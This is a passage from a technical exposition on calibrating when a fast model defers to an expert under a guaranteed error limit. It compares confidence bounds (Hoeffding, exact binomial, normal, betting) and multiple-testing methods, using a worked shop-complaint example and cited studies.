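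| Levels | Share of cases in each level | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.67 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.65 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.58 |

Most of the drop in coverage from 78% to 67% comes from the margin that the confidence bound adds for a sample of 500. The further drop comes from the size of the steps. If the five levels break at multiples of 20%, the rule can keep 60% of cases at a risk of 2.0% or 80% at a risk of 4.2%, with nothing in between. Twenty levels reduce coverage by only two percentage points, so moderate rounding does little harm.

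Stated confidence is prone to ties because models mostly give a few round numbers. On the logic puzzles in *PAC Reasoning*, the standard deviation of the deferral rate across 100 runs was 20.7 percentage points with stated confidence and 7.5 with token probabilities. Adding a tiny random number to each score breaks the ties and makes intermediate coverage possible, but the previously tied cases are then ordered at random.

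### Changing the order

A new score improves coverage only if it adds information that the old ranking lacked. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case with two groups. In the first, the model is always wrong but its uncertainty score is low. In the second, it is always right but the score is high. The rule would then usually send the whole second group to the expert unnecessarily.

Their remedy is *multicalibration*, which corrects the score separately for different clusters of cases:

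1. Divide a small labelled sample into clusters, which may overlap, and divide the range of U into bins.
2. For each combination of cluster and bin, subtract the average score from the observed error rate.
3. If the difference is larger than a set tolerance, add it to the score of every case in that combination.
4. Repeat until no difference exceeds the tolerance, then apply the corrections to the remaining cases.

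In the earlier variant of the shop's data, the fast model was confidently wrong about forged receipts. Suppose 40 complaints that rely on a photographed receipt have an average score of 0.05, but the model gets five of them wrong. Their error rate is 12.5%, so the correction adds 0.075 to their scores and moves them behind safer complaints. To apply it, the shop must be able to identify complaints that rely on a photographed receipt, even if it can't tell which receipts are forged.

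Candès and colleagues tested the method on news articles that a language model had labelled by political leaning. They used three bins and five clusters based on the outlet's leaning. The share of articles that needed no expert label rose from 13.7% to 16.7%, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points between runs, so a single run might show no gain. To check whether a score can be improved in this way, a user can train a second model to predict the fast model's errors. Rabanser and Papernot argue that if the second model predicts those errors better than the fast model's own confidence does, the score's ordering of cases still contains avoidable mistakes.

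Another approach is to retrain the fast model. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, introduced a fine-tuning method called Gatekeeper for a small model that defers to a larger one. It minimizes

L = w · L_right + (1 − w) · L_wrong.

L_right is the usual training loss, computed only on the examples the model currently gets right, and it pushes their confidence up. L_wrong, computed on the examples the model gets wrong, measures how far the predicted probabilities are from being equal across all answers, and it pushes confidence down. The weight w sets the balance between the two losses, and which examples count as right or wrong changes during training.

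On image and language tasks, a low w separated right answers from wrong ones best but made the small model less accurate overall. Rabanser and colleagues describe the model as unlearning part of the task to concentrate on easier cases. For the shop, fine-tuning that raised the fast model's total error rate from 5.6% to 8% would raise the minimum deferral rate under the 3% limit from 2.6% to 5%. Fine-tuning would still be worthwhile if the better ordering of cases prevented more deferrals than this increase added. Telling the language models to answer with low confidence when unsure, or to reply "N", did not reliably help.

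*Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) raises the question, left open by earlier work, of whether Gatekeeper's tuned confidence remains useful when inputs are corrupted. Gatekeeper also requires access to the fast model's weights, but a team that can use the model only through a text interface can still correct the scores by cluster.

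## Estimating the risk of one threshold from calibration data

Suppose the shop chose a threshold of 0.4 before looking at any labels. The average loss R̂ over all 500 complaints is then 1.8%, from nine errors. An upper confidence bound adds a margin to this average. Formulas for the margin make different assumptions about the losses, and at α = 5% the ones below give bounds between 2.8% and 7.3%. The shop's limit is 3%, so whether it can use the threshold depends on the formula.

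### Hoeffding's bound

Hoeffding's inequality requires the losses to be independent draws from one distribution and to lie between 0 and 1. It limits the chance that the average falls short of the true risk R by x or more:

1. For any s > 0, R − R̂ is at least x exactly when exp(ns(R − R̂)) is at least exp(nsx). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the mean of the first expression divided by the second.
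2. Because the losses are independent, that mean is a product of n equal factors E[exp(s(R − L))], where L is the loss on one case. For a loss between 0 and 1, each factor is at most exp(s²/8).
3. The probability is therefore at most exp(ns²/8 − nsx). This is smallest at s = 4x, where it equals exp(−2nx²).

Setting the last expression equal to α and solving for x gives the bound

R⁺ = R̂ + √( ln(1/α) / (2n) ).

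With 500 cases and α = 5%, the margin is 5.5 percentage points, so the bound is 7.3%. If losses can be as large as B instead of 1, the margin is B times as wide.

The margin is the same whether the sample contains no errors or 250, because step 2 has to hold for every possible distribution of losses. That includes the one with the largest variance, 1/4, where half the losses are 1. The variance of the shop's losses is about 0.018, or about one-fourteenth of that.

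A limit on the size of the loss is essential. Bates and colleagues show that a bound valid for every non-negative loss with a finite mean would have to be infinite in at least 1 − α of all samples, because a large loss can be too rare to appear in most samples and still dominate the average. If the shop measured its losses in dollars of compensation, it would need a cap on each payment or some other assumption about how widely payments vary.

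### The exact binomial bound

With zero-one loss, the distribution of the number of errors is known apart from R. It is binomial, so the chance of k or fewer errors in n cases is

P(K ≤ k) = Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) · Rʲ · (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The exact bound, which statisticians also call the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the largest risk at which this chance is still at least α. A computer finds it by trying different values of R. For nine errors, the chance is still 6.7% at a risk of 3%, and it falls to 5% at about 3.1%, which is the bound. The threshold of 0.4 therefore narrowly fails. With eight errors, the bound would have been 2.9% and the threshold would have passed.

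The bound falls below the true risk only when the sample has so few errors that, at the true risk, a count that low has a probability of less than 5%. Such samples turn up at most 5% of the time, so the bound holds at least 95% of the time.

Geifman and El-Yaniv use this bound, which they describe as the tightest possible for a single classifier. They describe Hoeffding's formula as a looser approximation. Because they limit accepted-case risk, they apply the bound only to the cases the model keeps. The shop's model made nine errors in the 400 complaints it kept, which gives a bound of 3.9%.

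The binomial formula doesn't cover fractional losses, such as the distance between two texts. For any loss between 0 and 1, Bentkus's inequality shows that the chance of an average as low as the observed one is at most e ≈ 2.72 times the corresponding binomial probability. Bates and colleagues use either this bound or one from a sharper version of Hoeffding's inequality, whichever is tighter. For the shop, the tighter bound is 3.5%.

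### The normal approximation

The average of many independent losses with finite variance approximately follows a normal distribution, by the central limit theorem. This suggests the bound

R⁺ = R̂ + z · σ̂ / √n,

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the observed losses and z is 1.645 for α = 5%. The shop's σ̂ is 0.133, so the margin is just under one percentage point and the bound is 2.8%. By this formula, the threshold of 0.4 passes.

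The formula works for fractional losses, takes one line of code and gives a narrow margin. *PAC Reasoning* uses it in its main algorithm. But the formula's guarantee holds only in the limit of a large sample, and the bound can be far too low when errors are rare. If the sample contains no errors, σ̂ and the bound are both 0, even with only ten cases.

*PAC Reasoning* measured the problem in the simulation described earlier, which has a tolerance of 4%. A second version divides both the error probabilities and the tolerance by four. All the calibration cases have expert labels. A formula gives the true risk at every threshold, so each selected threshold can be checked. The table gives the share of 1,000 runs in which the procedure selected an unsafe threshold, with α = 5%. The third column is the tolerance times the number of cases, which is the expected number of errors at a threshold whose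 true risk equals the tolerance.

| Calibration cases | Tolerance | Errors expected at the limit | Unsafe, normal bound | Unsafe, exact bound | Unsafe, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4% | 20 | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0% |
| 500 | 1% | 5 | 11.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 4% | 80 | 5.0% | 3.8% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 5.8% | 3.4% | 0% |

With rare errors and 500 cases, the normal bound led to an unsafe threshold more than twice as often as it should have. The 95% interval for that rate is 9.8% to 13.9%, so chance in the simulation doesn't explain the excess. The excess arises because, at a true risk of 1%, the normal bound for 500 cases is below 1% whenever the sample contains two errors or fewer, which happens in 12.3% of samples. A sample with few errors has both a low average and a low standard deviation, so the margin is narrowest when the average is furthest below the true risk. The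 exact bound is below 1% only with one error or none, which happens in 4.0% of samples. This rate is below the allowed 5%, not equal to it, because errors come in whole numbers.

The expected number of errors seems to predict the quality of the normal bound better than the number of cases does. The two rows with 20 expected errors have similar failure rates, although one has four times as many cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) finds that normal-theory error bars are adequate for benchmarks with thousands of examples but usually far too narrow for small, specialized ones. Its full title warns against using them with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but in the simulation even 500 seems too few when the risk is near 1%. Bates and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a million simulated samples per setting, and they recommend bounds with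 a finite-sample guarantee when the risk is small.

Hoeffding's bound never led to an unsafe threshold, but with 500 calibration cases it sent everything to the expert under both tolerances, because its margin of 5.5 points is larger than either. With 2,000 calibration cases the margin is still 2.7 points, so the rule again deferred every case under the 1% tolerance. Under the 4% tolerance, a threshold could pass if its observed risk was below about 1.3%, which in this simulation corresponds to roughly half of the cases.

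### Bounds based on betting

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives the most useful finite-sample bounds for fractional losses. For each possible value of the risk, the method sets up a game that would be fair if that value were correct, and rules the value out if a gambler would win too much.

Take a candidate value m, say 4%. A gambler who believes that the true risk is lower starts with one unit of money and chooses a stake b before each case. The loss L on that case then multiplies the money by

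1 − b · (L − m).

With b = 0.5 and m = 4%, a loss of 0 multiplies the money by 1.02 and a loss of 1 multiplies it by 0.52. If the risk is 4%, the average multiplier is 0.96 × 1.02 + 0.04 × 0.52 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α = 20 units in such a game is at most α = 5%.

The shop's data contain 491 losses of 0 and nine of 1. With m = 4%, the gambler ends with 1.02⁴⁹¹ × 0.52⁹ ≈ 46 units, which is more than 20 and so rules out a risk of 4%. With m = 3%, the same stake ends with only 3.8 units, so a risk of 3% remains possible. The final amount reaches 20 at m = 3.7%, so the upper bound on the risk is 3.7%.

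The stake may depend on earlier losses but not on the current one, and it must stay below 1/(1 − m) so that the gambler can't go into debt. These conditions keep the game fair, whatever the strategy. A good strategy stakes more when the losses vary little. Bates and colleagues use

bᵢ = min{ 1, √( 2 ln(1/α) / (n · σ̂²ᵢ₋₁) ) },

where σ̂²ᵢ₋₁ is an estimate of the variance from the cases before case i. It starts at 1/4, so the first stake for 500 cases is 0.22.

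The betting bound improves most on the other bounds when losses are fractional and similar in size. Suppose all 500 losses were exactly 0.018. The average would still be 1.8% and Hoeffding's bound would still be 7.3%, but the betting bound with a constant stake of 1 would be 2.4%. In Bates and colleagues' simulations, the betting bound was the tightest finite-sample bound for every smoothly varying loss they tried. They recommend it for all bounded losses except zero-one loss, for which the exact binomial bound is better.

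| Bound for nine errors in 500 | Losses it covers | Guarantee at n = 500 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | Finite variance | Approximate only | 2.8% |
| Exact binomial | 0 or 1 | Yes | 3.1% |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | Between 0 and 1 | Yes | 3.5% |
| Betting, constant stake of 0.5 | Between 0 and 1 | Yes | 3.7% |
| Empirical Bernstein | Between 0 and 1 | Yes | 5.1% |
| Hoeffding | Between 0 and 1 | Yes | 7.3% |

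(The empirical Bernstein bound is an older formula that also estimates the variance from the data, but with larger constants.)

Betting bounds have no closed formula, as *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out, so a computer has to search for the value of m. If the stakes adapt to the data, the bound also depends on the order of the cases. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest averaging the gambler's money over many random orders. Trying several orders and keeping the lowest bound would break the guarantee.

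In return, the shop can check the result after each label, because Ville's inequality covers the whole course of the game. Staff could label complaints one at a time and stop as soon as the gambler betting against m = 3% reaches 20 units, which takes 202 complaints with a constant stake of 0.5 and no errors. Recomputing the exact binomial bound after every complaint and stopping at the first success would not be valid, because each check adds another chance to pass by luck.

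Like the other bounds, the betting bound holds for each threshold separately but not for all thresholds at once, as *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) notes.

### The smallest useful calibration set

Even a perfect record proves little if it is short. With no errors in n cases, the exact bound is the risk p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = α, so it is at most ε when

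n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 1% and α = 5%, this gives 299 cases. With fewer than that, no threshold can pass, however good the fast model is. Hoeffding's bound with no errors is just its margin, which is at most ε when

n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2ε²).

For the same ε and α, this gives 14,979 cases.

| Tolerance, with α = 5% | Minimum cases, exact bound | Minimum cases, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 1,665 |
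| 1% | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,497,867 |

The exact minimum is close to 3/ε, so reducing the tolerance tenfold requires about ten times as many cases, compared with a hundred times as many under Hoeffding's bound. Reducing the failure probability α has a much smaller effect. At a tolerance of 1%, lowering α from 5% to 1% raises the exact minimum from 299 to 459. At the same tolerance and α = 5%, the betting bound with a constant stake of 1 needs 302 cases, only three more than the exact bound. The normal bound has no minimum, since a single case without an error gives a bound of 0.

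These minimums assume a sample without errors, but a fast model that keeps many cases will usually make some. At a tolerance of 1%, the exact minimum rises from 299 cases to 473 with one error and to 628 with two. These counts include deferred cases because overall risk is an average over every case that arrives.

The shop would want a bound close to the true risk, to avoid deferring many more cases than necessary. Bates and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, a calibration set large enough for the bound to be within 10% of the true risk. From simulations with α = 10%, they estimate that this takes about 1,000 cases for a risk of 10%, a few thousand for 1% and about 10,000 for 0.1%. Those figures are too low for zero-one loss, for which the normal approximation gives about 16,000 cases for a bound of 1.1% at a true risk of 1%.

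### Labelling part of the calibration set

The shop's staff had already decided all 500 complaints, but in many applications the expert labels don't exist yet, and getting each one takes time or money. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which divides labelling work between two models and a person, uses expert labels for only a random sample of the calibration cases. The procedure sends each case to the expert with probability π and records the loss divided by π. For each case it doesn't send, it records 0.

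Write g for the loss that counts at threshold u, which is ℓ if U(x) < u and 0 otherwise, and W for the recorded value. For a given case,

E[ W | case ] = π · (g/π) + (1 − π) · 0 = g.

Averaging over all cases gives E[W] = E[g] = R(u), so the average of the recorded values is an unbiased estimate of the overall risk. It remains unbiased if π differs from case to case, as long as π is above zero wherever a loss is possible. Complaints at or above the threshold need no label, because their loss is 0 by definition.

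The saving makes the estimate noisier. The variance of one recorded value is

Var(W) = E[ g²/π ] − R(u)²,

which for zero-one loss and a constant π is R/π − R². At R = 1.8% and π = 0.5, the variance rises from 0.0177 to 0.0357. If the estimate from 500 complaints still came out at 1.8%, the normal bound would rise from 2.8% to 3.2%. The range also grows, because an error now counts as 1/π = 2. Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the range, so it doubles to 10.9 points.

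If π is the same for every case, the shop doesn't need the weights. It can treat the labelled complaints as a smaller random calibration set of about 250 and apply the exact binomial bound to them directly. Even Hoeffding's margin narrows without the weights, from 10.9 points to 7.7.

Weighting is useful when π varies, because the shop can then ask the expert more often about cases where it expects errors. Suppose it can get about 250 labels for the 400 complaints below the threshold. It could ask about each complaint with probability 0.625. Alternatively, it could use a probability of 0.25 for the 150 complaints with scores below 0.1, where the fast model made no errors, and 0.85 for the other 250. In the shop's data, the second plan reduces the variance from 0.0285 to 0.0209. But an error among those 150 complaints would count as 4, and if two of the nine errors were there, the variance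 would be 0.0321, higher than with equal probabilities. The estimate is unbiased even if the uncertainty score is poor, but the plan needs a good score to reduce the variance. Very small values of π are risky because they give errors large weights, and Hoeffding's margin depends on the smallest π.

### Resampling does not add evidence

*PAC Reasoning*, like Candès and colleagues, adds a step before the coin flip. The procedure draws a case at random from the n calibration cases, flips the coin for that case, records the weighted loss, and puts the case back. It repeats this m times. *PAC Reasoning* uses π = 0.5 and m = n/π in its experiments, which means 1,000 draws for 500 complaints.

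The average of the m recorded values can differ from the true risk for two reasons. If L̄ stands for the average loss over the n cases in the pool, and μ̂ for the average of the recorded values, then

μ̂ − R = (μ̂ − L̄) + (L̄ − R).

The first term is the resampling error, which becomes negligible as the number of draws m grows. The second is the error in the pool, which arises because its 500 complaints are only a sample of all complaints. For zero-one loss, the variance of this second error is about R(1 − R)/n, which doesn't depend on m.

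Suppose the 1,000 draws average 1.8%. The standard deviation of the recorded values, divided by √1,000, is 0.60 percentage points, and the normal formula again gives a bound of 2.8%. But this bound applies to L̄, the share of errors in these 500 complaints. L̄ also varies around the true risk, with a standard deviation of about 0.59 points. The combined standard deviation is 0.84 points, so a normal bound on the true risk should be 3.2%, which is over the shop's limit.

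Leaving out the second term can make the margin too narrow. When errors are rare and m = n/π, the two terms have almost the same variance, so the correct margin is about √2 times as wide as the one in the formula. By the normal approximation, a bound with a nominal failure probability of 5% would then fall below the true risk about 12% of the time. The normal bound's trouble with rare errors is an additional problem, since it appeared in the simulation above, which labelled every case and involved no resampling.

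*PAC Reasoning* proves in its appendix that the normal bound is valid for the pool average as m grows, but states that increasing m alone does not bound the risk for future cases. Its guarantee for the selected threshold assumes a valid bound on that risk, which the resampling algorithm does not provide by itself.

If the shop made a million draws from the 500 complaints, the resampling error would almost vanish and the formula would give a bound of about 1.83%. The shop would be back to comparing the observed error rate with its limit. By the millionth draw, each complaint would have been drawn about 2,000 times, and drawing it again would add no information about the complaints that will arrive next month.

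Replacing the normal formula with Hoeffding's or a betting bound doesn't solve this. The draws are independent only once the pool is fixed, so any bound computed from them applies only to the pool. One valid remedy is to divide α between the two sources of error. From an average of 1.8%, the shop could use the normal approximation to conclude with 97.5% confidence that the pool contains at most 14 errors. The exact 97.5% bound for 14 errors in 500 cases is 4.7%, which accounts for both sources of error but is too high to be useful here.

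The simpler design of Zeng and colleagues avoids the problem because it visits each case once. Its recorded values are independent draws from the same distribution as future cases, so their spread already reflects both the coin flips and the choice of pool. It also makes better use of the expert. In 1,000 draws with π = 0.5, the resampling procedure asks for a label about 500 times, but many requests are repeats. By a formula in *PAC Reasoning*, the expected number of different complaints that need a label is

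n · [ 1 − (1 − π/n)ᵐ ] ≈ 316.

Visiting each complaint once with π = 0.5 takes about 250 labels and gives the same standard deviation of 0.84 points.

Candès and colleagues label a fixed dataset, so they have no pool error. They want to bound L̄ itself, and more draws bring the bound closer to it. Drawing without replacement is more efficient because every request then yields a new label. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas extend the betting method to this case by updating the rate the gambler bets against after each draw. For example, suppose the gambler is betting against an error rate of 3% in a dataset of 500 items, which would mean 15 errors. If the expert has checked 400 items and found nine errors, the remaining 100 would have to contain six, so the gambler bets against a rate of 6% on the next draw. Once the expert has checked every item, the dataset's error rate is known exactly.

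## Choosing among many thresholds without losing the guarantee

An upper confidence bound holds only for a threshold that the shop chose before it saw the labels. If the shop computes a bound for each of its five candidates and then picks one that passes, it favours thresholds whose bounds are low by chance.

Suppose the true accepted-case risk were just above 3% at all five thresholds, making them all unsafe, and the fast model kept 150, 260, 340, 400 and 440 complaints as before. Each exact binomial bound would be 3% or less in under 5% of samples. But at least one of the five would be 3% or less in about 8.3% of samples, and a shop that accepts any passing threshold would then adopt an unsafe rule. The excess over 5% is moderate because the thresholds share most of their complaints. With five independent bounds, the chance that at least one passes could reach 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

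### Testing in a fixed order

*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids the problem by restricting the search. In the form that *PAC Reasoning* uses, it has five steps:

1. Before looking at the calibration data, fix a grid of thresholds u₁ < u₂ < … < u_K.
2. Start from û = 0, the all-to-expert fallback. Its overall risk is zero, so it needs no test.
3. Compute the bound R⁺(u₁) with the full α. If it is at most ε, set û = u₁ and move up to u₂.
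4. Continue upwards and stop at the first threshold whose bound exceeds ε. Ignore all later thresholds, even if some of them would pass.
5. Return û, the last threshold that passed.

If the first candidate fails, the expert answers everything. The table gives the shop's exact bounds, with α = 5%.

| Threshold u | Errors among complaints kept | Bound on overall risk | Bound on accepted-case risk |
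|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 of 150 | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| 0.2 | 2 of 260 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 5 of 340 | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| 0.4 | 9 of 400 | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 16 of 440 | 4.8% | 5.5% |

With a 3% limit on overall risk, thresholds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 pass the test and the search stops at 0.4, so the shop sets its threshold at 0.3. The fast model settles 68% of complaints and the staff decide the rest. If the shop had simply compared the observed error rate with the limit, it would have chosen 0.4 and the fast model would have settled 80%, so the guarantee lowers coverage by 12 percentage points. With a 3% limit on accepted-case risk, the search stops at 0.3 and returns 0.2, which leaves the fast model 52% of complaints.

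A finer grid doesn't use up more of α. Eight errors in 500 would still pass under the overall limit, so with closely spaced thresholds the shop could have gone beyond 0.3, up to the point where the ninth error enters. The shop must still fix the grid in advance. When the aim is to label a fixed dataset, the items' own scores can serve as the grid, as they do for Candès and colleagues, because they are known before any labels arrive. Their rule returns the first score that fails instead of the last that passes, but the result is the same because they count the loss on items with scores up to and including u, then defer every item at or above the returned score.

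### Why one bound is enough

The shop computes several bounds, but the proof in *PAC Reasoning* needs only one of them to hold:

1. If every threshold on the grid has a true risk of at most ε, any result is safe.
2. Otherwise, let u\* be the first threshold in the sequence whose true risk exceeds ε. Nobody knows which one it is, but the population and the grid determine it, so it doesn't depend on the calibration sample.
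3. If the procedure returns an unsafe threshold, that threshold is u\* or a later one. The search stops at the first failure, so u\* must have passed.
4. If u\* passed, then R⁺(u\*) ≤ ε < R(u\*), which means that the bound at u\* was below the true risk.

Since u\* is a fixed threshold, the last event has a probability of at most α, and so

P( R(û) > ε ) ≤ P( R⁺(u\*) < R(u\*) ) ≤ α.

The guarantee for û holds however the tests depend on each other, and even if the bounds at other thresholds are wrong. If the bound is only approximately valid, as with the normal approximation, the guarantee is approximate too.

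The four steps also work if the risk falls again at some later threshold, because the search can't reach that threshold without passing u\*. Fixed-sequence testing is therefore valid for accepted-case risk. In the example where the accepted-case risk is just above 3% everywhere, the first candidate is unsafe and passes only if all 150 complaints are free of errors. That happens in about 1.0% of samples, compared with 8.3% for an unrestricted search.

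The order does affect how many cases the fast model keeps. Suppose the shop had put a threshold of 0.05 at the start of its grid, and the fast model had kept 60 complaints there without an error. The bound on accepted-case risk would be 4.9%, because 60 complaints are too few to show a risk below 3%. The search would stop immediately and send everything to the staff, although 0.1 and 0.2 would both have passed. The shop can avoid this by starting at a threshold that keeps at least 99 complaints, the minimum for a 3% limit, and preferably more. It can estimate that number from the scores of other complaints, which need no labels. (The overall limit doesn't have this problem, because deferred complaints count towards the sample of 500.)

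The forged receipts create a different problem, because with those errors the observed accepted-case risk was 3.3% at 0.1 but 2.7% at 0.2. Even with 50,000 complaints at the same error rates, which would put the bound at 0.2 at a safe 2.9%, a search upwards from 0.1 would stop at the first step and never test 0.2.

### Taking the largest threshold that passes

A simpler rule is to compute all the bounds and take the largest threshold that passes. This gives the same result as fixed-sequence testing whenever the bound never falls as u rises, because every threshold after the first failure then fails too. The exact bound on overall risk has this property because raising the threshold can add errors but can't remove any, while the sample size stays at 500. Hoeffding's bound has it too, because it adds the same margin at every threshold to an average that never falls as u rises.

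Other bounds can fall as the threshold rises:

- The bound on accepted-case risk drops from 4.9% to 2.0% when the number of error-free complaints grows from 60 to 150.
- The normal approximation can drop when losses are fractional. If each of 100 cases has a loss of 0.02, the bound is 2.01% when the rule keeps 99 of them and 2.00% when it keeps all 100, because the losses then no longer vary.
- A betting bound whose stakes adapt to earlier losses may drop, since an extra early loss makes the later stakes smaller.
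- If the shop draws a new random sample of labels for each threshold, chance alone can make a later bound lower.

With bounds like these, the two rules can disagree, and the proof above covers only the fixed sequence. A search that works down from the largest threshold to the first one that passes also lacks the guarantee, because it tests the riskiest thresholds first and any of them could pass by chance.

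### Dividing α over the grid

A user who wants to search freely can do so by using a smaller α at each threshold. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) frames this choice as hypothesis testing. The hypothesis for each candidate threshold is that its risk exceeds ε, and the p-value measures how surprising the data would be if that were true. For zero-one loss and overall risk, the p-value is the chance of seeing no more errors than were observed if the risk were exactly ε. This is 0.25% for the shop's threshold of 0.3 and 6.7% for 0.4. A p-value is at most α exactly when the corresponding bound is at most ε, so the two forms of the test agree.

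The method then needs a procedure that limits the *family-wise error rate*, the chance of approving even one unsafe threshold. The user may pick any threshold the procedure approves, even by a criterion computed from the same calibration data.

The best-known such procedure is the *Bonferroni correction*, which tests each of K candidates with a failure probability of α/K. The chance that any given bound is too low is then at most α/K, so the chance that at least one is too low is at most α. With five candidates, the shop would test each at 1%. Under the overall limit, the result stays the same, because the bound at 0.3 rises only from 2.1% to 2.6%. Under the accepted-case limit, no threshold passes. The bound is 3.2% at 0.2 and 3.02% at 0.1, the latter just over the limit. A threshold of 0.1 would have passed with 152 error-free complaints instead of 150.

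The Bonferroni correction gets stricter as the number of candidate thresholds grows. For a thousand candidates, α/K would be 0.005%, and even an error-free threshold would need 326 kept complaints to pass instead of 99. The correction also has to hold for the worst-case overlap between tests, so the actual failure rate is usually well below α. By contrast, the failure rate of fixed-sequence testing equals the chance that the first unsafe threshold passes, which can be as high as α. Angelopoulos and colleagues found in their experiments that fixed-sequence testing gave large gains over Bonferroni.

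They also describe procedures between the two. One starts the sequence at several points on the grid, chosen in advance, and divides α by the number of starting points. With the forged receipts and 50,000 complaints, the shop could start at both 0.1 and 0.2, with 2.5% for each search. The first search would fail immediately, but the second would pass at 0.2. A more general procedure, sequential graphical testing, gives each threshold an initial share of α. When a threshold passes, its share is divided among other thresholds by weights fixed beforehand, which makes them easier to approve. Fixed-sequence testing is the special case where the first threshold starts with all of α, which moves to the next threshold after each pass.

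A *simultaneous* or *uniform* bound takes a more demanding approach. With probability 1 − α, it lies above the true risk at every threshold at once:

P( R(u) ≤ R⁺(u) for every u on the grid ) ≥ 1 − α.

The user can then choose both the threshold and the tolerance after seeing the bounds. Angelopoulos and colleagues carefully developed a bound of this kind and found that it performed poorly. They had expected this because risk control doesn't require every bound to hold.

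The shop can limit two risks at once without splitting α further. For each threshold, it takes the larger of the two p-values, so a threshold passes only if it passes both tests. For example, with limits of 2% on overall risk and 4% on accepted-case risk, a threshold of 0.2 passes both tests but 0.3 fails the one for overall risk, so a fixed sequence returns 0.2.

### Binary search and a gap in its proof

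Geifman and El-Yaniv try to reduce the cost by testing only a few thresholds. Their algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, limits accepted-case risk with the exact binomial bound:

1. Sort the n calibration cases by confidence, and let k be log₂ n, rounded up.
2. Set the threshold at the middle case, and compute the bound for the cases kept there, with a failure probability of α/k.
3. If the bound is below the limit, move to a threshold that keeps more cases. Otherwise, move to one that keeps fewer.
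4. Halve the remaining range each time, and after k steps return the last threshold together with its bound.

If the last test failed, the returned bound may exceed the limit, so the user has to check it. With about 5,000 calibration images from CIFAR-10, k is 13, and the algorithm divides α by 13 instead of 5,000.

On the shop's grid of five thresholds, a binary search needs at most three tests, so each would be allowed a failure probability of 1.67%. The search would start at 0.3, which fails, and move to 0.2, which passes with a bound of 2.95%. The shop could then keep 52% of its complaints under the accepted-case limit, whereas the five-way split allowed it to keep none. It therefore matters whether dividing by three is valid.

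The proof sketch applies the single-threshold bound at each of the k steps, with a failure probability of α/k, and adds up the k probabilities. This is correct if the k thresholds are fixed in advance, but only the first is, because each later one depends on the labels. There are two possible thresholds at the second step and four at the third, and over 13 steps the search could reach almost any of the 5,000.

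The chance of failure at one step can exceed α/k. Suppose the first threshold passes in half of all samples. If it passes, the search moves to a higher threshold that keeps almost the same cases. If it fails, the search moves to a much lower threshold that keeps so few cases that its result is nearly independent of the first. The bound at the higher threshold is too low only in samples with unusually few errors, and the first threshold passes in nearly all of these, so the higher threshold contributes almost the full α/k to the chance of failure. The lower threshold contributes about half of α/k, since the search goes there half the time. The bound at the second step is therefore too low with a probability of nearly 1.5 α/k.

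Dividing by k can be justified if the true risk only rises with the threshold and the grid is fixed in advance. If a safe threshold fails its test, the search moves down and visits only safe thresholds from then on. An unsafe threshold can therefore pass for the first time only if every earlier test gave the right answer, which means the search has so far followed the path it would take if the true risks were known. That path is fixed and contains at most k thresholds, so the probabilities of passing the unsafe ones on it add up to at most α. A shop could use this argument for overall risk, but not for accepted-case risk, which the algorithm was designed to limit, because accepted-case risk can fall as the threshold rises.

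The algorithm may still meet its guarantee in practice, because the tests share cases, which tends to make their failures coincide, and the exact bound is somewhat conservative. In all six settings that Geifman and El-Yaniv report for CIFAR-10, the error rate on the test images was below the bound, but six single runs are too few to confirm a failure probability of 0.1%.

Later papers have repeated the guarantee without addressing the gap. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) applies the algorithm to identifying molecules from mass spectra and restates both the binary search and the division by k. Huang and colleagues describe the algorithm as a scan from high to low confidence that returns the largest confidence threshold to pass. Taken literally, this threshold keeps the fewest cases of any that pass. If their code follows the description, this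 could explain why the method accepted only about 1% of answers in their programming test.

A simple solution is to divide α among all the thresholds in the grid, so that the path of the search no longer matters. *SIFT* (2026), a method for verifying the faithfulness of written reasoning, does this for a finite set of thresholds fixed in advance, but its guarantee holds only for large samples. Fixed-sequence testing also works, and for the shop it gives the same 52% as the binary search.

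### Selecting low-risk cancer patients

The choice between these methods also arises in medicine. Sesia and Svetnik (2025), in *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon*, consider a trial of less intensive treatment that should enrol only low-risk patients, so that at most 10% of them suffer an adverse event within three months. A survival model estimates each patient's probability of remaining free of the event, and the trial enrols those above a threshold. The 10% limit therefore applies to accepted-case risk.

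Some patients leave the study before the three months are over, so their outcomes are unknown. To compensate, the estimate gives each observed event a weight of one over the estimated probability that the patient was still under observation at that time. Sesia and Svetnik mostly use normal approximations for the bounds and recommend finite-sample bounds when the rule selects about 15 patients or fewer. They compare three ways to choose the threshold:

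| Calibration | How it chooses the threshold | Guarantee for the chosen rule | Patients selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | The most permissive threshold whose own bound passes | None | Many |
| Uniform | The most permissive threshold under a simultaneous bound | High probability | Few |
| Sequential | Fixed-sequence testing from two starting points | High probability | In between |

Pointwise calibration did not reliably keep the event rate within the limit in their experiments. For the uniform version, they prefer a bootstrap to Bonferroni. The bootstrap simulates how the estimates at different thresholds vary together, so its bounds can be much tighter if the estimated risk changes smoothly.

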